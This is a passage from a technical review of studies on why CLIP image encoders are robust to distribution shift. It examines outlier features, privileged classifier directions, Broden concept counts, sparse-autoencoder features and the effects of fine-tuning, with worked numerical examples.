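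### Similar findings in other encoders

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a replication on other encoders. It examines the modality gap, the tendency of images and texts to occupy separate regions of the shared space, in OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/16 trained with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss. Most coordinates had nearly the same mean for images and texts, but a few had very different means, and two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. These coordinates varied a lot for one kind of input and hardly at all for the other.

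Schrodi and colleagues also set coordinates to zero, starting with those whose means differed most, and rescaled the vectors to length one. On both MS-COCO and ImageNet, accuracy first dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they removed more coordinates.

The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the removed coordinates carried useful information, as the paper's numerical example shows. In the example, the image vector is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its matching text is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong text is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The first coordinate is large in all three.

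1. With all four coordinates, the image's cosine with the correct text is 0.995 and with the wrong one 0.975, so the correct text wins.
2. Without the first coordinate, the cosines are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong text wins.
3. Without the second coordinate as well, the correct text wins again.

When the large coordinate is present, all three vectors point in almost the same direction, and the small coordinates change the cosines only slightly. Removing the large coordinate and rescaling the vectors gives the small ones far more weight, which can reorder the matches even if the large coordinate was the same for both texts. Schrodi and colleagues did not repeat the removal on the five distribution shifts, so their experiment doesn't show whether such large coordinates affect robustness.

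Results from Schrodi and colleagues also make the size of the training set a more plausible explanation for the lack of outlier features in ImageNet-Captions CLIP. They measured the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector in CLIP models trained on unfiltered web data. On ImageNet, this distance grew from 0.81 for models trained on up to 12.8 million pairs to 0.96 for those trained on up to 12.8 billion. If a few coordinates cause most of the distance in those models too, outlier features and robustness may both grow with the amount of training data without either affecting the other. This is a conjecture, because Schrodi and colleagues measured neither kurtosis nor ER.

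Very large coordinates in CLIP had caused a practical problem before Crabbé and colleagues linked them to robustness. *ANSEL Photobot* (2023) describes a robot that photographs events and uses CLIP to choose the frames that best match a phrase. Its developers found that two coordinates were much larger than the others in every text vector, as was a different pair in every image vector. Frames with unusually high values in the two text coordinates matched every phrase well, and the most extreme of them was a very poor photograph. The developers fixed this by setting every coordinate above 0.3 to zero and rescaling the vectors.

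Outlier features don't require training with text either. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on images alone, a few coordinates grew exceptionally large during training and stayed large across images and across patches of the same image. The paper recommends normalising the features before using them. These values come from the vectors for individual patches, before the final normalisation, so they are not directly comparable with the kurtosis of CLIP's output.

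Crabbé and colleagues believe they were the first to observe outlier features outside language models and outside transformers. They may well be right about non-transformers, since their ResNets have these features, but outliers had already been reported in vision models. *ANSEL Photobot* described the large CLIP coordinates in February 2023, and *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), which Crabbé and colleagues cite in the 2023 version of their paper, recorded outliers in the hidden layers of a vision transformer. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) later found that some patch vectors inside vision encoders have very large values, in similar coordinates across different images.

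These findings make it likely that large, stable coordinates are common in big image encoders. None of the later works compares the size of these coordinates with accuracy on the five shifts, so the evidence linking them to robustness still comes only from the models that Crabbé and colleagues tested.

### Kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates

A further problem is that one can change a model's kurtosis without changing anything it predicts. The zero-shot classifier uses only the cosine between an image vector $h$ and a text vector $t$. If $Q$ is a rotation of the whole space, then

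$$\cos(Qh, Qt) = \cos(h, t).$$

Rotating all the image and text vectors in the same way therefore leaves every score unchanged, along with the model's accuracy on every test set and its ER. But a random rotation removes the outlier features, because it spreads a large value over all the coordinates and leaves the vector with a kurtosis of about 3. In the earlier example, the value of 20 disappears, and the typical size of a coordinate becomes about 1.3.

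So robustness at the output can't require outlier features as such. They could still be a useful sign of robustness if training that makes encoders robust also tends to produce large individual coordinates. After the rotation, there is still a direction in which the image vectors have a large component. In the 2024 version, Crabbé and colleagues extend the idea of an outlier feature to such directions. They point out that if two coordinates are large, the component along the direction halfway between their axes is large too.

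### Kurtosis as a warning sign

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that practitioners could check for outlier features to get a rough sense of a pretrained model's robustness. The check only requires running the encoder on ordinary images and calculating the kurtosis of its output, without labels or images from the shifted distribution. For example, a company that wants to classify drawings with a downloaded encoder could run the check before collecting any labelled drawings.

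Among the 28 models of the 2023 version, all twelve with a kurtosis above 6 have an effective robustness (ER) of at least 7 points, so treating a value above 6 as a sign of robustness produces no false positives in this group. A kurtosis below 6 is much less informative and a poor reason to reject a model, because it could come from a supervised ResNet with no robustness or from a fine-tuned DataComp model with 15 points of ER.

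For these 28 models, the rule picks out exactly the zero-shot CLIP models, and anyone who downloads a model usually knows already whether it is one. Kurtosis would be more useful for an encoder whose training is secret or poorly documented, but Crabbé and colleagues have the least evidence for such encoders. Their robust models with outlier features all learned from image-text pairs by CLIP's method or a similar one. An encoder such as DINOv3 would be a better test of the rule, since it also develops very large coordinates but learns without text.

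Robustness also depends on the kind of shift, whereas kurtosis gives one number per model. For example, CLIP models trained without drawings are robust on new photographs but much less so on sketches. Kurtosis measured on ImageNet photographs can't reveal whether an encoder has this weakness.

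## Directions that dominate the classifier

A large coordinate in the activation vector affects a prediction only if the classifier gives it weight. If the corresponding column of $W$ is all zeros, the coordinate's size has no effect on the class scores. Crabbé and colleagues therefore examined $W$ together with the activations to see whether the classifier relies on the directions in which CLIP's activation vectors are large.

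Zeng (2026) points out in *DEFTS* that a zero-shot classifier's prediction depends only on the part of the image vector that lies in the span of the class-name vectors, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. With ten classes, the span has at most ten dimensions out of several hundred. ImageNet's thousand class names span the whole space of the CLIP ViT-L/14 that Zeng used, so that classifier gives every direction at least some weight. OpenAI's ResNet-50 outputs vectors with 1,024 dimensions, and a thousand names can span at most 1,000 of them, so at least 24 directions have no effect on its scores. The directions that do affect a classifier's scores can differ in how much weight they get.

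### Splitting a classifier into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top h)\,u_i .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the representation, each $u_i$ is a list with one number per class, and each $\sigma_i$ is a positive number called a singular value. The second formula shows that each piece measures how far an activation vector $h$ extends along $v_i$, multiplies that number by $\sigma_i$, and adds the product to the class scores in the proportions given by $u_i$. All the $v_i$ and $u_i$ have length one, so $\sigma_i$ alone shows how strongly the classifier responds to $v_i$. The $v_i$ are also perpendicular to each other, so no two pieces respond to the same part of $h$.

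A large singular value doesn't guarantee that a direction matters in practice, because the encoder might rarely produce anything along it. Crabbé and colleagues therefore multiply two quantities:

$$\text{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\big| .$$

The left factor is the direction's singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The right factor is the average absolute cosine between the direction and the activation vectors of $N$ ImageNet images. Both lie between 0 and 1. A privileged direction has an importance far above the average. The ratio of the largest importance to the average summarises a model in one number.

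A made-up classifier with four classes and three coordinates shows how the score works. The last column gives the class scores for an image with $h = (6, 3, 2)$.

| Class | Weight on coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Beagle | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 24.5 |
| Teapot | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| Coffee mug | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 21.5 |

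1. The three columns of weights are perpendicular to each other, so the directions $v_i$ are simply the three coordinates. The singular values are the lengths of the columns, which are 8, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.
2. Suppose the only other image is a coffee mug with $h = (6, -2, -3)$. Both activation vectors have length 7, so the average absolute cosines are 6/7, or 0.86, for the first direction and 2.5/7, or 0.36, for each of the others.
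3. The importance scores are 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.69 for the first direction and 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 for each of the others.
4. The average importance is 0.25, so the ratio of the largest to the average is about 2.7. With three directions it cannot exceed 3.

Rotating the space changes a model's kurtosis but not its importance scores, because the directions $v_i$ rotate too. The scores can therefore reveal a dominant direction even if it is spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates. But the ratio can be as large as the number of directions, so it is, like kurtosis, hard to compare between encoders of different widths. The absolute cosine also can't distinguish a component that varies with the content of the image from one that is the same in every image.

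### Privileged directions in the three kinds of model

Crabbé and colleagues found in the 2023 version of their paper that every robust zero-shot model has one strongly privileged direction, and some have a few milder ones. Fine-tuned CLIP models usually still have a privileged direction, but it is less important, and the supervised ImageNet models have none.

Ranking the models by importance matches their order of effective robustness (ER) better than ranking them by kurtosis does. Fine-tuned and supervised models have nearly the same kurtosis, but the fine-tuned models fall between the supervised and zero-shot models in importance. The YFCC classifier that Fang and colleagues built without a text encoder also fits this pattern, because it is somewhat robust and has privileged directions despite its low kurtosis. Based on this case, Crabbé and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the link between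 privileged directions and robustness also holds for models that learn only from images.

The two ResNets trained with CLIP on YFCC-15M are exceptions. Fine-tuning made their privileged direction stronger, although it lowered their ER. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the low ImageNet accuracy of the zero-shot versions. If they are right, importance reflects both the classifier's ImageNet accuracy and its robustness.

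### A privileged direction without robustness

The 2024 version added ImageNet-Captions CLIP, which also has privileged directions but has no effective robustness. Finding privileged directions in a new model is weak evidence that it is robust, so Crabbé and colleagues stopped using them as an indicator. They kept outlier features, which ImageNet-Captions CLIP lacks.

The main text and appendix of the 2024 version describe the ImageNet-Captions case differently, so it isn't entirely clear how strong that model's privileged directions are. It is also only one model, and a weak one. Even so, it reveals the same problem that the 2023 kurtosis comparison had. All the non-robust models had trained on ImageNet's labels, so the lack of privileged directions in supervised models could come from how $W$ was obtained.

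### Removing the least important directions

Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether the classifier needs all of its directions by setting singular values to zero one after another, starting with the smallest, and tracking accuracy and ER. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero removes only the contribution of the encoder's output along $v_i$. Sorting directions by singular value gives nearly the same order as sorting them by importance (rank correlation 0.96).

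In 2023, researchers found that they could remove about 80% of the directions from the zero-shot models without substantially affecting accuracy or effective robustness (ER). They concluded that the remaining 20% explain the models' high ER and that privileged directions play a crucial role in it.

For the 2024 version, Crabbé and colleagues repeated the experiment on fine-tuned and supervised models and found that these, like zero-shot models, keep their performance with a fifth of their directions. They wrote that having a low-rank classifier, one that a small number of directions can approximate well, is not necessarily an indicator of robustness. This reading is better supported than their earlier one. A supervised model with almost no ER can lose the same share of its directions and keep its performance, so needing only a small subset can't be what makes CLIP robust.

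Once Crabbé and colleagues removed more than 80% of the directions, the ImageNet accuracy of the supervised models fell substantially faster than that of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. The supervised ResNet-50 started 10 points ahead, but the curves still crossed. Crabbé and colleagues infer that the zero-shot model's most important directions separate ImageNet's classes better than the supervised model's do, and they take this as further evidence that privileged directions matter.

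It is evidence about the top fifth as a group, which is about 100 directions in an encoder with 512 outputs. The single direction that stands out in the importance scores can't do much alone. If a zero-shot classifier keeps only $v_1$, the score of class $k$ is

$$\sigma_1\,(v_1^\top h)\,u_{1k},$$

where $u_{1k}$ is the entry for class $k$ in $u_1$. The winner is always the class with the largest entry when $v_1^\top h$ is positive and the class with the smallest entry when it is negative. Such a classifier never predicts more than two of the thousand classes, so it gets at most 100 of the 50,000 validation images right, or 0.2%. Any ability to tell whippets from beagles must involve other directions.

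The pruning experiment removes directions from least to most important, so the top direction always goes last, when no others are left and accuracy has already collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that the least important directions are dispensable, but it can't show that the most important one is necessary.

The low rank may also be partly a feature of ImageNet. Zeng tested a related classifier on 12 datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14. It compares each image with the average image of every class, using only the part of the vectors within the span of the class names. On 11 of the datasets, accuracy fell when Zeng dropped the directions that account for as little as 5% of the variance among the class-name vectors. ImageNet was the exception. With a thousand class names, there are apparently directions to spare, but a classifier with a shorter list of classes may need nearly all of the ones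 it has. (With only a few labelled images per class, dropping 5% helped, presumably because it removed noise.)

### A large contribution that may cancel out

The importance score measures how much a direction adds to the class scores, but only differences between those scores decide the class. In the made-up example, the first direction has 19 times the importance of either of the others, but it adds the same 6 × 4 = 24 points to each of the four class scores. Without it, the scores are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and whippet still has the highest score by the same margin. Removing the second direction, which has an importance of only 0.036, ties whippet and teapot at 25 points each.

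The privileged direction of a real zero-shot model may work in much the same way. The reasoning below relies on related measurements, none of which tests this direction on the five shifts.

CLIP's text vectors for different class names have much in common, as one would expect, since the names are all short English noun phrases and are put into the same sentences before encoding. *ReCLIP* (2023), which adapts CLIP to new datasets without labels, reports an average cosine of 0.82 between the vectors for the ten class names of CIFAR-10. It identifies the first singular direction as the component that most of them share, and removing it lowers the average cosine to 0.0005. *GenZSL* (2025) made the same correction for a dataset of bird species, and the average similarity between classes fell from 0.57 to almost zero.

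If ImageNet's thousand class-name vectors had an average cosine of 0.57, as the bird names do, in a space of 512 dimensions, their shared component would be large enough to produce a dominant singular value.

1. Each row of $W$ has the same length, which we can set to 1 because the constant $1/\tau$ cancels in the importance score. The squares of all the singular values then add up to 1,000.
2. The largest squared singular value is at least 1 + 999 × 0.57, or about 570.
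3. At most 430 is left for the other 511 directions, so their average singular value is at most $\sqrt{430/511}$, or 0.92.
4. The largest singular value is at least $\sqrt{570}$, or 23.9, which is about 26 times that average.

The encoder's half of the score could be high because the image vectors also share a component. In the CLIP ViT-B/32 that Levi and Gilboa measured, a component that is the same for every photograph accounts for nearly half of the average squared length of the image vectors. If part of it lies along the direction shared by the class names, every image has a sizeable cosine with that direction, whatever the image shows.

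This would also explain why supervised models have no privileged direction. For a training image with activation vector $h$, the usual classification loss changes row $k$ of $W$ in proportion to

$$(y_k - p_k)\,h,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $y_k$ add up to 1 over the thousand classes and so do the $p_k$, so the changes to the rows add up to zero. Training on labels therefore has no tendency to build up a component that all the classes share. (This is only approximately true for the optimiser that Crabbé and colleagues used, which rescales each change separately.) In a zero-shot model, by contrast, $W$ comes from the text encoder with its shared component already in place. The same is true of ImageNet-Captions CLIP, robust or not. Fine-tuning starts from the text-derived matrix, so some of the component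 should survive it.

The YFCC classifier without a text encoder doesn't fit this account, because it learned $W$ from labels and still has privileged directions. Its labels were distributed extremely unevenly across classes, and some classes had no images at all. For a class with no images, $y_k$ is always 0, so every training image pushes that class's row of $W$ away from $h$. This could make a direction that separates common classes from rare ones dominant. This is a guess, but uneven labels would then be another source of privileged directions unrelated to robustness.

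Some experiments support the idea that the shared component carries little information about the class. *ReCLIP* gave each image the most common prediction among its nearest neighbours, which it found first in the full span of the class-name vectors and then in that span without the first singular direction. Removing the direction left accuracy at 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and changed it from 77.8% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.1% to 63.3% on SUN397, a collection of scenes. It also improved another method, which spreads labels from the class-name vectors to nearby images, from 45% to 82% on CIFAR-100 and from 33% to 70% on SUN397. Zeng found that subtracting the average class-name vector before computing the span improved accuracy with a few labelled images. However, none of these methods is the ordinary zero-shot classifier, and they all compare vectors in ways that the shared component can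 distort.

The shared component cancels exactly only if every class has the same amount of it. In the example, raising the teapot's first weight from 4 to 4.6 adds 3.6 points to its score, and the classifier then labels the photograph of the whippet as a teapot. Because images have such large components along the privileged direction, even slight differences between the classes could change the prediction.

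Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found inequalities of this kind. They moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other along the line between the two averages. For an image of class $y$, if $\delta_c$ is the change in the score of class $c$, a correct prediction switches to $c$ when

$$\delta_c - \delta_y > s_y - s_c,$$

where the right-hand side is the original lead of the correct class. A change that is equal for all classes has no effect. The actual changes were unequal, because some class-name vectors extend further along that line than others. When Sato and colleagues moved the vectors too far, predictions piled up on the classes that this inequality favours. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between a class's predicted advantage and the number of images assigned to it was 0.84. The line between the averages isn't the top singular direction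 of $W$, but both involve a component that the class names largely share.

The privileged direction may mildly bias the classifier toward some classes. If photographs and sketches have equally large components along it, that bias is the same on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets. If sketches have smaller components, the bias is weaker for them, and the direction could affect robustness.

One could test this by setting only $\sigma_1$ to zero in a zero-shot model and measuring accuracy on ImageNet and the five shifts again. The remaining vectors should not be rescaled, because rescaling, which Schrodi and colleagues did after removing large coordinates, can itself reorder the classes. If the shared component cancels, accuracy and ER should hardly change. If the direction does contribute to robustness, accuracy on the shifts should fall by more than the new ImageNet accuracy predicts.

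## Counting the concepts a representation encodes

The importance score shows how heavily a classifier relies on a direction, but not what in an image produces a large value along it. To investigate this, Crabbé and colleagues compared each direction with human labels of what images contain. They also used this comparison to count the visual concepts that a model encodes. In 2023 they concluded that a high count was a sign of robustness, but they withdrew that conclusion in 2024 after adding a control model.

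### Testing a direction for a concept

The labels come from Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images that illustrate 1,197 concepts. The concepts include scenes (street), objects (flower), parts (headboard), textures (swirly), colours and materials, and one image can show several concepts. The following procedure tests whether a direction $v_i$ detects streets.

1. Take the images that contain a street and an equal number that don't.
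2. Run the encoder on each image and measure how far its activation vector extends along $v_i$.
3. Sort the images by that value, largest first.
4. For each street image, calculate the share of street images among all the images down to that point in the list. The mean of these shares is the average precision.

The average precision is 1 if all the street images come first and about 0.5 if the order is random. Suppose there are four street images and four others. If one of the others comes fourth, ahead of the last street image, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, which average 0.95. If it comes third, they are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8, which average 0.89. Crabbé and colleagues count a concept as encoded if the average precision is at least 0.9, so the street concept would count in the first case but not in the second. They report that their conclusions also hold with thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

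The directions they test are the ones into which singular value decomposition splits the classifier matrix $W$. A model's concept count is the number of concepts that at least one of these directions detects:

$$N_{\text{unique}} = \Big|\big\{c : \text{AP}_i^c \ge 0.9 \text{ for some } i\big\}\Big| .$$

A concept needs only one direction out of hundreds to pass, so some concepts could pass by luck. If a concept had only five positive and five negative images, a random order would put all five positives first once in 252 tries, and the chance that at least one of 512 unrelated directions would do so is about 87%. With ten images of each kind, the chance would be about 0.3%. Rare concepts may therefore inflate every model's count.

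The count also depends on $W$. A different $W$ on the same encoder would give different directions, and a concept that lies between two of them might not reach 0.9 on either. The count can therefore differ from the number of concepts that a classifier trained to detect them could read out of the representation.

### Counts that don't follow robustness

The table shows counts from the 2023 version of the study, with each model's effective robustness (ER). The last row is the YFCC classifier that Fang and colleagues built without a text encoder.

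| Encoder | Model | ER, in points | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP, zero-shot | 31 | 702 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned | 14 | 555 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised on ImageNet | 2 | 635 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI CLIP, zero-shot | 21 | 507 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned | 8 | 311 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised on ImageNet | <1 | 418 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M CLIP, zero-shot | 7 | 652 |
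| ViT-B/16 | YFCC classifier without a text encoder | 4 | 621 |

For each encoder, the zero-shot models encode more concepts than the fine-tuned and supervised ones. Crabbé and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reduced the number of concepts in two CoCa models, from 674 to 530 in one and from 747 to 629 in the other. In 2023 they called the zero-shot models' richness in concepts a signature of effective robustness.

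The paper's own results already gave reasons to doubt that the number of encoded concepts explains robustness. OpenAI's ResNet-50 has three times the ER of the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M but encodes 145 fewer concepts. The count also puts the fine-tuned and supervised models in the wrong order. Fine-tuned CLIP keeps a good part of its robustness but has the lowest count for both encoders, while the supervised models have almost no robustness but rank in the middle. No single threshold would separate robust from non-robust models across all encoders, since the supervised ViT-B/16 encodes more concepts than OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50.

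The zero-shot, fine-tuned and supervised versions of a model share most of their concepts. Of the 702 concepts in OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/16, 516 are also in both other versions, and only 77 are in neither. The zero-shot ResNet-50 has 105 concepts that the other two versions lack, about a fifth of its total. During fine-tuning, concepts found only in the zero-shot model become a smaller share of what the model encodes, while concepts common to all three become a larger share. Concepts found only in the supervised model don't always become much more frequent, so fine-tuning seems to remove concepts more than it adds the ones that supervised training would produce.

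### The missing control

As with kurtosis, the 2023 comparison could not show whether a high concept count is associated with robustness, learning from text or the absence of class labels. It again lacked a control, ImageNet-Captions CLIP, which learned from text but is not robust.

For the 2024 version of their paper, Crabbé and colleagues obtained three variants of the model from Fang and colleagues. The variants differ in the text paired with the training photographs: titles only, titles and descriptions, or titles, descriptions and tags. In the paper's tests, they score between 25% and 28% on ImageNet and 9% or 10% on the shifted datasets, so all three have an effective robustness (ER) within one percentage point of zero.

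The first two variants are not robust, but they encode about as many concepts as some of the robust zero-shot models. Crabbé and colleagues therefore concluded that a high concept count does not indicate robustness. They now attribute high counts to language supervision.

The variant with tags narrows that explanation. It encodes barely more concepts than the supervised ResNet-50, even though it learned from the same source of photographs as the other two, with the same loss and more text. So training with language isn't enough to produce a high count, and adding text can lower it. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that tags may be less diverse than titles and descriptions. Tags also often name the class, like "telephone" on the photograph of the payphone, so a model might match images to texts mostly by class and learn little else. Tags would then work much like labels, and training on labels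 also lowers the count. This explanation is speculative, and with only one model per variant, chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

If the tags variant had been the only non-robust CLIP model available as a control, its low concept count would have seemed to confirm the 2023 conclusion. The kurtosis result depends less on the choice of control, because kurtosis was close to 3 in all the non-robust CLIP models.

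The language explanation is also open to some doubt. The zero-shot models get $W$ from the text encoder, so the directions tested for concepts come from language even if the image encoder doesn't. Directions derived from class names might align better with things that people have names for, which are the only things Broden labels. This can't fully explain the counts, because the fine-tuned models start from the same matrix and end with the lowest counts. One could test the effect of the directions by keeping a CLIP encoder fixed, training a new $W$ on ImageNet labels, and counting again. If the count fell to the level of a supervised model, the higher count would depend more on the choice of directions than on the encoder.

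The YFCC classifier, which the 2024 version leaves out, is compatible with either view. It has no text encoder and encodes 621 concepts, close to the supervised ViT-B/16's count and 81 fewer than OpenAI's CLIP. But the study has no CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on YFCC, so it isn't clear how much of that difference comes from the text. For a cleaner experiment, Crabbé and colleagues propose training on identical images with different kinds of text, perhaps written by a multimodal model.

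The 2024 version keeps the older claim only in an appendix, which describes the concept count as a good proxy for tracking ER because the count, like kurtosis, follows ER as one moves a model's weights from the zero-shot version to the fine-tuned one. This doesn't help anyone compare two models that were trained separately.

### What the dominant directions respond to

Concept probing also gives a rough idea of what the privileged direction, the one with by far the highest importance score, responds to. In OpenAI's two zero-shot ViT-B models, the three concepts this direction detects best are the textures meshed, flecked and perforated. In the ResNet-50, the top three include knitted and chequered. In the ResNet-101, the direction responds to moon bounces, other inflatable games and ball pits, which Crabbé and colleagues group with the textures because all of them show regular alternating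 patterns.

After fine-tuning, the best-detected concepts become places: a tennis court for the ViT-B/32, a martial arts gym for the ViT-B/16, a mountain pass for the ResNet-50 and a flight of stairs for the ResNet-101. Crabbé and colleagues summarise this as a shift from generic texture information to more concrete concepts.

The contrast is less consistent across all the training sets. A texture is the best-detected concept in seven of the thirteen zero-shot models listed. Others respond most to a wheat field, a temple or an ice cream parlour. In three models, including both trained on DataComp, no Broden concept reaches 0.9 on the privileged direction, the score the study requires to count a concept as encoded. The best score for DataComp's ViT-B/32 is 0.67.

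It is surprising that the direction an object classifier weights most heavily is associated with textures. This would make more sense if the direction is mainly the component that all the class names share, as the similarity between text vectors suggests. A picture of a texture is typically a close-up of a surface with no object in it, so it could sit at one end of a direction that separates images with objects from images without them. Such a direction would do little to distinguish one object from another. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would only require looking at which images fall at the opposite end.

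### Many concepts on each direction

A direction can detect more than one concept, and researchers call it polysemantic when those concepts are unrelated. For example, one neuron in an older image classifier responds to both cats and cars. Polysemantic directions are normally found by inspecting images by hand, which is impractical for thousands of directions. Crabbé and colleagues instead count the Broden concepts that each direction detects at 0.9 or more and average the counts over all directions.

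| Training data | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 6.4 | 7.8 | | |
| CC-12M | 5.3 | | | |
| LAION-400M | | | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| LAION-2B | | | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| DataComp | | | 14.1 | |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles | 10.5 | | | |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles and descriptions | 10.5 | | | |
| ImageNet-Captions, with tags | 4.5 | | | |

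The average number of concepts per direction ranges from 3.0 to 16.0, and the main divide is between the vision transformers and the robust ResNets. Among the ResNet-50s, models with more concepts per direction are, if anything, less robust. OpenAI's model has the highest ER and the lowest average, followed by CC-12M and then YFCC-15M. Two of the models with no robustness have the highest averages.

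Concepts are also spread over several directions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, each of the 512 directions encodes an average of 14.5 concepts. This gives about 7,400 matches between directions and concepts for 702 concepts, or more than ten directions per concept on average.

Crabbé and colleagues infer that CLIP models are highly polysemantic, since Broden has no duplicate concepts. But distinct concepts can still be closely related. A direction that detects meshed, flecked and perforated surfaces adds three to the count, though it may respond to a single property, such as a fine repeating pattern. The averages are better read as an upper limit on how many unrelated Broden concepts a direction detects.

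### Concepts found without a list

If concepts and directions match this poorly, researchers can learn the directions from the data, as Kempf and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. This method doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but it can't provide a better concept count because the researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder learns (the dictionary size).

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tie such features most directly to distribution shift, in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained an autoencoder on a zero-shot CLIP model and applied it unchanged to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. They then measured how many of the original features stayed active, how much variance the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and how similarly the fine-tuned and zero-shot models arrange images (CKA, which is 1 for identical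 arrangements).

| Version | CKA with zero-shot | Variance not reconstructed | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Weights averaged with the zero-shot model | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on any change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

Morelli and colleagues find that ordinary fine-tuning keeps only 19% of the features, whereas in Crabbé and colleagues' Broden results the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 still encoded at least 516 of the zero-shot model's 702 concepts, or 74%. The methods measure different things, because Crabbé and colleagues take new directions from each model's own classifier, while Morelli and colleagues reuse the dictionary learned before fine-tuning. That dictionary leaves an unreconstructed variance above 1 on the fine-tuned model, which means it fits worse than an output of all zeros would. A concept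 that moved to a new direction would count as lost under this method, even if the model could still detect it.

The last row, which is the most informative about robustness, shows the result of adding the squared distance between the new and old activation vectors to the training loss. A third of the features still changed, yet Morelli and colleagues write that such penalties recover most of the robustness. Keeping the overall arrangement of the images therefore seems to matter more than keeping each feature.

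Their own method, SAE-FT, targets the features themselves. If $s_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the fine-tuned model and $m_k$ is 1 when the zero-shot model already used that feature for the same image and 0 when it didn't, the added penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} (1-m_k)\,|s_k| ,$$

where $p$ is the size of the dictionary. Only newly activated features cost anything. A further term discourages changes that the dictionary can't express, so the model has to adapt mainly by reweighting features it already uses. In the paper's illustration, a fire truck that the zero-shot model takes for a pickup truck becomes recognisable when "ladder" gains weight and "red paint" loses it. Morelli and colleagues report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifts. This is an intervention on features, but it also limits how far the whole representation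 moves. To credit the features, one would have to compare it with the plain distance penalty at an equal amount of movement.

Other studies describe CLIP's features without relating them to the five shifts. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on both the image and text vectors of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They examined robustness to adversarial attacks. Most features responded to both images and texts, for example those about outdoor scenery. Some responded mainly to texts, often about feelings, and others mainly to images. One of the two randomly chosen image features they show responds to repeating patterns of many shapes and colours, which resemble the textures on the privileged directions. Their results also suggest caution about autoencoders, because the images that activated a feature most strongly were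 only slightly more alike for the autoencoder's features than for CLIP's raw coordinates (0.120 versus 0.113 on their similarity measure).

A concept's name also doesn't specify what the model uses to detect it. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a "dog" feature may depend on the whole animal or just on a patch of fur. They separated the two kinds by shifting the crop of an image by one patch and checking whether a feature's response stayed on the same content. By this test, 17,329 features in CLIP's ViT-B/16 were local and 7,247 depended on the wider image. Removing the local features lowered the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier from 74.8% to 64.9%, while removing the others raised it to 75.5%. In a larger model with higher-resolution input, removing either group raised accuracy. The distinction should matter for sketches, which keep a dog's outline but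 not its fur, but a Broden count does not distinguish between the two kinds of dog detector.

CLIP also localises concepts poorly. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected image encoders to a language model and interpreted each patch with an autoencoder trained on the language model's text. They checked whether the patch that responded most strongly to "cat", for example, lay on the cat. With the smallest language model, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2 and 70% for I-JEPA, which both learn without captions, but in only 20% for CLIP. CLIP did better with other language models but still trailed. Its robustness on the five shifts evidently doesn't require precise localisation of this kind.

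None of these results relates differences between the features of zero-shot and supervised ImageNet models to effective robustness. Ro and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Thasarathan and colleagues that could help make this comparison. It trains autoencoders jointly on several vision models to find the features they share. The comparison would again need ImageNet-Captions CLIP as a control, which may be difficult because the autoencoders that Kempf and colleagues trained on their ImageNet-Captions models gave features that were hard to interpret.

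## Fine-tuning and the loss of robustness

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet's labels produces a less robust model with the same architecture, pretraining data and starting weights. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between CLIP and supervised ImageNet models. If a property of the representation explains robustness, it should weaken as robustness does, but unrelated properties may weaken too because fine-tuning changes the whole network.

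### Effective robustness during training

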